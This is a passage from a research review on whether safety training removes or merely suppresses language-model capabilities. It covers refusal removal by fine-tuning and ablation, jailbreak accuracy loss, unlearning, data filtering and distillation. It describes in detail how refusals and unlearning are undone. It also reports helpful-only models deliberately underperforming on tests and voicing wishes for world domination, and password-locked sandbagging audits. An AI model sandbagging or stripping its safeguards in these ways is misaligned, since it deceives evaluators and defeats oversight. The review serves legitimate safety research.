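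In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmless requests that it tended to refuse, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. A language model then rated the harmfulness of its answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after fine-tuning on the harmless requests it had tended to refuse, and 4.64 after fine-tuning on openly harmful data. Scores were also higher when the model had initially refused more of the requests. In four matched data sets with identical answers, it initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests, and scored 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 after fine-tuning.

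Fine-tuning on requests the model initially refused did not always undo refusal. The model had refused 91% of the training requests in one other data set and 94% in another, but after fine-tuning it answered 69% of harmful requests with the first and only 5% with the second. The training requests in the second data set shared a superficial feature, so the model could learn to comply when it saw that feature and keep refusing otherwise. In the terms used for safety training, the first data set seems to have taught a broad offset towards compliance, and the second an offset limited to requests with that feature.

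These experiments are better evidence that abilities survive than experiments that undo refusal by training on harmful examples. The training answers here were harmless, so any harmful knowledge in the model's later answers must already have been in the model. But Wang and colleagues did not measure how accurate those later answers were, and their two measures of harm gave different results. In one series of runs, 94% of responses to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but the average harmfulness score was only 2.47, so many of those responses apparently gave little help even though they did not refuse.

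### Equal compliance, unequal ability

*Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of undoing refusals in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded the model's own harmful responses, and removing the refusal direction. All three gave harmfulness scores of about 4.6 to 5.0 out of 5. The table shows the effects on two ordinary abilities, school mathematics and programming.

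| How refusals were undone | Mathematics, Qwen | Mathematics, Llama | Programming, Qwen | Programming, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not undone | 71.3% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 68.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 81.5% | 84.1% | 68.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 69.4% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 66.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.1% | 0.7% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, Llama could solve almost no school mathematics problems, yet the judge still gave its harmful answers nearly the highest possible score. The harmfulness score therefore does not measure competence. Llama may not have lost its mathematical skill completely, though. Its score for following instructions fell from 60.3% to 23.6%, so some of its failures could be due to answers in the wrong format.

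The reinforcement learning results are the most informative about whether capabilities survive safety fine-tuning, because this method gives the model harmful requests without example answers to imitate. Training on selected categories of harm also made the models comply in other categories. A reward can still teach a skill through trial and error, but broad compliance with little loss of performance elsewhere looks much more like a change in the odds of refusing.

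These models could also still recognise harm. They classified the requests they had just complied with as violations of safety policy and judged that a safe assistant should refuse them, about as reliably as the original models did. When Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to reflect on safety standards first, harmful behaviour fell close to its original level. This fits the view that detecting harm and refusing are separate, and that the link between them was weakened while detection stayed intact. After supervised fine-tuning, however, the models' judgements of harm collapsed along with their refusals.

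A model that refuses less does not necessarily perform better. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) tested small Qwen models on legitimate, defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code. Suppressing the refusal direction raised the average score only from 0.46 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised compliance with harmful requests outside the permitted tasks from 10% to 47%, though this figure is based on only ten requests per model. Training on security tasks raised the score to 0.87, with 13% compliance with the harmful requests.

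Refusal therefore explained little of the models' poor performance. The much larger gain from task training could mean that the training elicited a security skill the models already had, or that it taught them the skill. Isaac and Gervais controlled for side effects, for example by removing random directions and by training on ordinary tasks alone, but they did not include a model known to lack the skill.

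### Whether the bypass or the safety training causes the loss

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Jailbroken models often answer badly, which could mean that safety training damaged the ability or that the jailbreak itself got in the way. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, separated these explanations by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about biology, and made Llama models refuse them through either an instruction or fine-tuning. The original model then provided a baseline from before the refusals. Their measure is

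jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions the model answers, so a failed jailbreak does not count as a loss of ability. A tax of zero means the answers are as accurate as before.

The loss of accuracy varied widely among the eight kinds of attack. The most damaging one reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics by about 91%, from 93.9% to below 10%. But an instruction that cancelled the refusal instruction restored the original accuracy. Fine-tuning that reversed the refusal training also largely preserved accuracy. The models' scores in subjects they had not learned to refuse stayed about the same.

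The smallest loss among the methods is the relevant measure of how much ability refusal training removed. If one method restores the original accuracy, the model still had the ability after refusal training, and the losses under other methods must come from those methods. By this reasoning, refusal training removed little or no ability in these experiments.

That conclusion applies to a light form of safety training. Nikolić and colleagues used fewer than 10,000 refusal examples per subject, and mathematics is among the skills that models practise most. Commercial safety training is longer, and may penalise particular harmful answers as well as reward refusals. To test commercial safeguards, Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to mention crimes or weapons, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. Jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26% relative to equally strange but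 harmless versions. The tax therefore also occurs with commercial safeguards, but the comparison cannot show what safety training removed because it did not include a version of Claude without that training.

More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five science benchmarks with known answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. The loss also varied by task, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least.

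Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different attacks and scored the results differently. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, which gives a capable model more chances to answer correctly. They also scored every question, so their losses include any refusals. Their models differed in generation and training as well as size.

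Their results suggest that the jailbreaks themselves caused the loss. They compared the same safety-trained model with and without a jailbreak, so any earlier damage from safety training would have affected both scores. Most of the jailbreaks disguised the text, and in a sample of answers from three models, accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with how well the model could read the disguised question. Jailbreaks that added more text also reduced performance more. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on average even in a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to comply with everything, which had few refusals left to bypass.

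### Helpful-only models as a baseline

A helpful-only model is one that its developer has trained to comply with every request. Developers use them to test for dangerous abilities, because refusals would otherwise hide the results. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to versions without safety training, which would provide the missing baseline for questions that really are dangerous. But a helpful-only model may differ from the ordinary version in more than its willingness to answer.

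*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined five of these models, three based on Claude and two on Qwen. It found several side effects:

- **Leftover refusals.** The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. It also often expressed regret when a user questioned it about a harmful answer it had given.
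- **Misaligned answers.** A Qwen-based model called Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions in reply to harmless questions and sometimes wished for world domination.
- **Sycophancy.** Most of the models supported users who described delusions.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** When a prompt gave the model a goal and indicated that high arithmetic scores would interfere with it, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the standard version.

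The last of these matters most for recovery tests, because a baseline model that sometimes underperforms on purpose would make an ability look weaker than it is. However, the test gave the models an explicit goal, and most of the other helpful-only models underperformed no more than their standard versions.

To find the source of the side effects, the researchers trained three models of their own to comply with harmful requests, and many of the same problems appeared. When they replaced the harmful requests with the same amount of harmless data, the models kept refusing harmful requests and did not become seriously misaligned. Adding training on a written description of a coherent helpful-only character reduced most of the problems, though the models still validated delusions. The side effects come from how developers usually undo refusals and are not an unavoidable result of compliance.

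The Qwen models also show that removing refusal may not restore a model's original answers. Qwen's developers trained them not to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The version without its refusal direction no longer refused these questions, but it often gave answers that strongly favoured the party and played down human rights concerns. If later training introduced this slant, it rewrote the model's answers as well as teaching it to refuse. The slant could also have come from the pretraining text, and the comparison cannot settle this because it does not include the base model.

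Base models are also an imperfect baseline. When the researchers trained several of them to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics, some often refused harmful requests. A reference model can therefore also need elicitation before its score reflects its ability well.

### Models with a known hidden ability

The most direct way to evaluate a recovery test is to try it on a model whose hidden ability has already been measured. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it does not. They count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings out good answers without itself supplying the skill, so a locked model's performance with the password shows which capabilities it has. They then tried to recover that performance by fine-tuning, without using the password.

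On programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked example cannot teach a model to program, so this is clear evidence that the demonstration brought out an ability the model already had. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Weaker demonstrations recovered less. For explanations of errors in code, even good demonstrations never restored the model's full performance, although the model reached that level when given the password.

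Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. A single-letter answer gives the model much less information about what the trainer wants than a full worked solution does. The abilities were equally present in both cases, so the amount of data needed for recovery depends partly on how informative the examples are, and slow recovery is not good evidence that an ability is gone.

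Reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's programming performance when the model already produced some correct answers. It did poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because there were too few correct answers to reward. The same problem could arise with a safety-trained model that almost never answers dangerous questions correctly.

Locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, the training that locked them also taught them to imitate strong answers whenever the password appeared. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, but they still needed few examples.

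A test for hidden abilities must also avoid false positives. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which secretly underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which ones. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the other models too. Even using training, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. A higher score after further training is therefore weak evidence of a hidden ability unless researchers know how much an ordinary model would improve.

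Training the models to stop refusing did not restore the hidden performance, and neither did demonstrations of other tasks where they were not underperforming. These models underperformed by giving wrong answers, so there were no refusals to undo. Reversal studies have the same limit. If safety training taught a model to give vague or incomplete answers to dangerous questions as well as to refuse them, someone could remove every refusal and still get poor answers from a model capable of good ones.

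## What removal looks like when it is attempted

Refusal training is meant to change how a model responds to a request, and any loss of knowledge is a side effect. Researchers use other methods to deliberately delete knowledge from a model or withhold it. If safety fine-tuning removed abilities, they should be about as hard to restore as that knowledge.

### Unlearning and what counts as removal

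Unlearning is further training that tries to delete particular knowledge from a finished model. The researcher collects a forget set of unwanted material and a retain set of material that the model should still handle well. Common methods include:

- **Gradient difference** trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well.
- **RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal states towards a random direction when it reads forget-set text, and keeps them near their old values on retain-set text.
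- **NPO** (negative preference optimization) lowers the probability of unwanted answers, much as DPO does for rejected ones.
- **Training on wrong answers** teaches the model false versions of the facts.

Questions about the forget set show whether the model still gives the answers, but not whether it still contains them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second world in which the year was 1949, and a second model trained on that world's text. Unlearning has removed the fact only if nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

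I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Checking this directly would require pretraining many models on altered histories, so Deeb and Roger use a practical test instead.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The test needs facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Deeb and Roger apply unlearning to all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them (628 multiple-choice questions), and test it on the rest (157 questions).

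Retraining can teach the model to answer questions of this kind again, but it cannot supply the answers to the test questions. If accuracy on those questions returns, the answers must have been in the weights before retraining. A control supports this reasoning. The researchers invented people and birth years, then retrained a model that had never seen them on some of the birthdays. Its accuracy on the others reached at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

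The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years in which events happened, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on facts left out of the retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. The recovery rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with the strength of each method set so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. Retraining brought back most of the unlearned years even after stronger RMU had cut the model's accuracy on retained material to 25%.

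The recovery rate slightly overstates what returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which recovers 83% of the original margin over guessing.

The invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, were easier to delete. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy on the untrained birthdays must also have been below 35%, close to the control's 31.2%. RMU, however, left most of the birthdays recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, refusal may also be easier to remove than knowledge of chemistry, since refusal comes largely from fine-tuning and the knowledge largely from pretraining.

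The test could miss knowledge that a model hides separately for each fact, since retraining on some facts would then not expose the others. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed some birthdays while answering questions about others, and trained the concealment into different layers from the knowledge. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% before retraining and 83% after, so the test can detect fairly selective hiding. But the test works only for independent facts, not for a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

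Later studies mostly agree that unlearning leaves knowledge behind. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearned facts return without new knowledge being added. For five methods, they usually returned more often when a question required several reasoning steps. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that tries to make a model forget everything outside a chosen domain, but a little ordinary fine-tuning afterwards raised the attack success rate to about 40%. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found residues of erased concepts in small networks, and these could re-emerge during unrelated training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies shared syntax as a hidden cause of such recovery, which suggests that a recovery test could fail because its sentences have the wrong form.

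### Refusal training and unlearning on the same model

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches directly, using versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, protected by RMU, NPO and DPO. DPO trained the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer on hazardous questions.

The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after brief fine-tuning on harmless text outside the forget set. The researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

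| Protection | Accuracy with protection | After brief harmless fine-tuning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

Refusal training was no easier to undo than RMU, a method designed to delete knowledge. After fine-tuning on more of the same harmless text, all three models recovered fully. NPO best resisted the brief fine-tuning, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. However, it also lowered general knowledge scores from 58.1% to 52.1%.

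The DPO training rewarded refusals and penalised correct answers, and accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, even on a test unaffected by refusals. But the lost accuracy returned after further training on text that did not contain the answers, so the penalty had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

Łucki and colleagues also tried to read the answers directly from the models' intermediate layers. At the best layer, accuracy was 48.2% for the refusal-trained model but only 31.8% for the RMU model, even though fine-tuning restored the RMU model's knowledge more completely. Failing to find knowledge in a model's internal states is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A recovered score also doesn't guarantee a useful model, since some attacks on the RMU model restored most of its multiple-choice accuracy but not its ability to hold a conversation.

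### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Data filtering removes the relevant text before pretraining, which avoids the need to delete knowledge later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons and used the WMDP biology questions as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

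Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical keywords, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version removed only 5.0% in the final stage, because it ran the flagged documents through a trained classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

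Always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on the benchmark, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

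The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. This amount of fine-tuning is still modest, about 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining.

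The contrast was even clearer after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Unrelated training can expose hidden knowledge, so the unchanged scores suggest that the filtered models had little or no hidden knowledge.

Filtering removed facts but not the models' ability to read a technical passage and apply it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking did suppress the ability to use supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave broader protection, but none of the protections withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

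Filtering training data also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Another group trained models on data without toxic text, but these models were not consistently harder to make harmful by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents, but need no particular fact to be rude or agree to a harmful request. If so, filtering can keep a model from learning how to do something dangerous, but the model may still try to help with it.

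Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. At the largest size they trained, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the token-filtered model's training computation to predict medical text equally well. To match a model trained with whole documents removed, it needed about 1/30 of that model's computation.

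They then trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. So a model can learn to refuse questions it could not have answered.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Filtering requires labels for the whole training corpus and a new pretraining run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a less demanding method, starting with an experiment on what can be learned from a model's outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

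When all the models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the English-only model. A randomly initialized network that had been trained on the same imitation task was about as slow as the English-only model. The same happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills. Two models can therefore give nearly identical outputs and still differ greatly in what they can quickly learn. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites several other studies in which knowledge remained after outputs collapsed.

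This led to a two-step method that applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a new network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new network has none of the old weights, where hidden knowledge could survive. In the best cases, the distilled networks relearned the unwanted skill about as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

A cheaper variant starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a fresh network:

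new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the scale of the noise. Increasing α slowed relearning but meant that repair required more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% as much computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Results were weaker on a realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. Distillation slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but general knowledge scores fell by almost 5% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

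### Recovery on three measures

The next table compares the approaches by how well the model performs after the best available elicitation, what recovery requires, and whether recovery extends to facts outside the retraining data.

| Approach | Performance after elicitation | Data needed to recover | Untrained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Close to the original | Little, and it can be harmless | Return |
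| Unlearning | Close to the original for pretrained knowledge | Often little, and it can be harmless | At least 88% recovery for pretrained facts |
| Distillation after unlearning | Rises slowly in small models | Close to filtering in the best cases | Not tested separately |
| Filtering | Stays low unless training or the prompt supplies the knowledge | From 0.1 million to over 300 million tokens of relevant text | Did not return after training on Wikipedia |

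The wide range for filtering shows that token counts from different studies are not comparable. They depend on the size of the model, the subject and, above all, what each study counts as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to difficult questions. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which reports the figure of 0.1 million, measured how well a model predicted medical papers and stopped when the model matched an unfiltered one trained on educational web pages. Much of that gap may close simply because the model gets used to the style of medical papers.

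Comparisons within one study are safer. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They measured how many tokens of biology text brought each version back to the unfiltered model's level:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
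| Confining biology to certain weights during training, then deleting them | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the filtered models took roughly two thirds of that amount of biology text, whereas restoring the RMU model took about a tenth. Before comparing the models' losses on biology, Shilov and colleagues fitted a correction to the logits so that a drop in the probability of biological words would not be mistaken for missing knowledge. Logit adjustment separates the same two effects in a classifier.

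Studies differ on how hard RMU is to undo compared with filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took two thirds as many tokens as undoing document filtering, and a thirteenth as many as undoing the removal of individual tokens. Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing RMU took about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing filtering, but they applied RMU to models that were already filtered, so their figure measures what RMU adds to filtering.

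### Whether anyone can show that knowledge is gone

A failed attempt to recover a capability may only mean that the method was too weak. Earlier tests found RMU robust to a standard automated jailbreak, for example, but Łucki and colleagues defeated it by adapting the attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can look robust after retraining on retained material alone, yet regain most of the forgotten content when the retraining includes the forget set. Including the forget set may partly reteach the content, however. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

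Researchers who accept this objection can still measure degrees of removal by how much effort it takes to restore the ability. The natural comparison is with the effort needed to teach it to a model that never had it. If the two are equal, any traces left in the weights are of no practical use to that method of recovery. The measured effort is an upper limit on what recovery requires, because someone may find an easier method.

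For filtered models, the training data also provides evidence that the knowledge is absent, because a model cannot contain an unguessable fact that never appeared in its training text. Real filters miss some documents, and models can infer some facts from others, but researchers can study these limits without trying every possible attack.

Measuring how much retraining restores a capability also has problems, as the newest results show. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of pretraining and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. A model with about a billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the advantage was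 only threefold. Every model they tested eventually reached the unfiltered level, and 2.09 million tokens was only 0.01% of what the largest model had seen in pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the extra steps removed medical knowledge that slipped past the filter or made medicine harder to learn. If they made it harder to learn, the amount of retraining needed to recover the medical knowledge would overstate how much was missing. Deeb and Roger make the same criticism of relearning time as a measure, since some methods deliberately slow down fine-tuning. When they tested one such method, a wide search over training settings recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model.

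Token counts also leave out the cost of obtaining suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more for little extra money, but that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A method that someone can undo with ordinary web text therefore offers much less protection than one that requires expert material to undo, even if both take the same number of tokens.

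An internal measurement might one day replace some of this testing. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a score for how accessible forgotten knowledge remains inside a model before any retraining. Across models, the score correlated with later recovery at 0.35, but it could not predict which facts would return.
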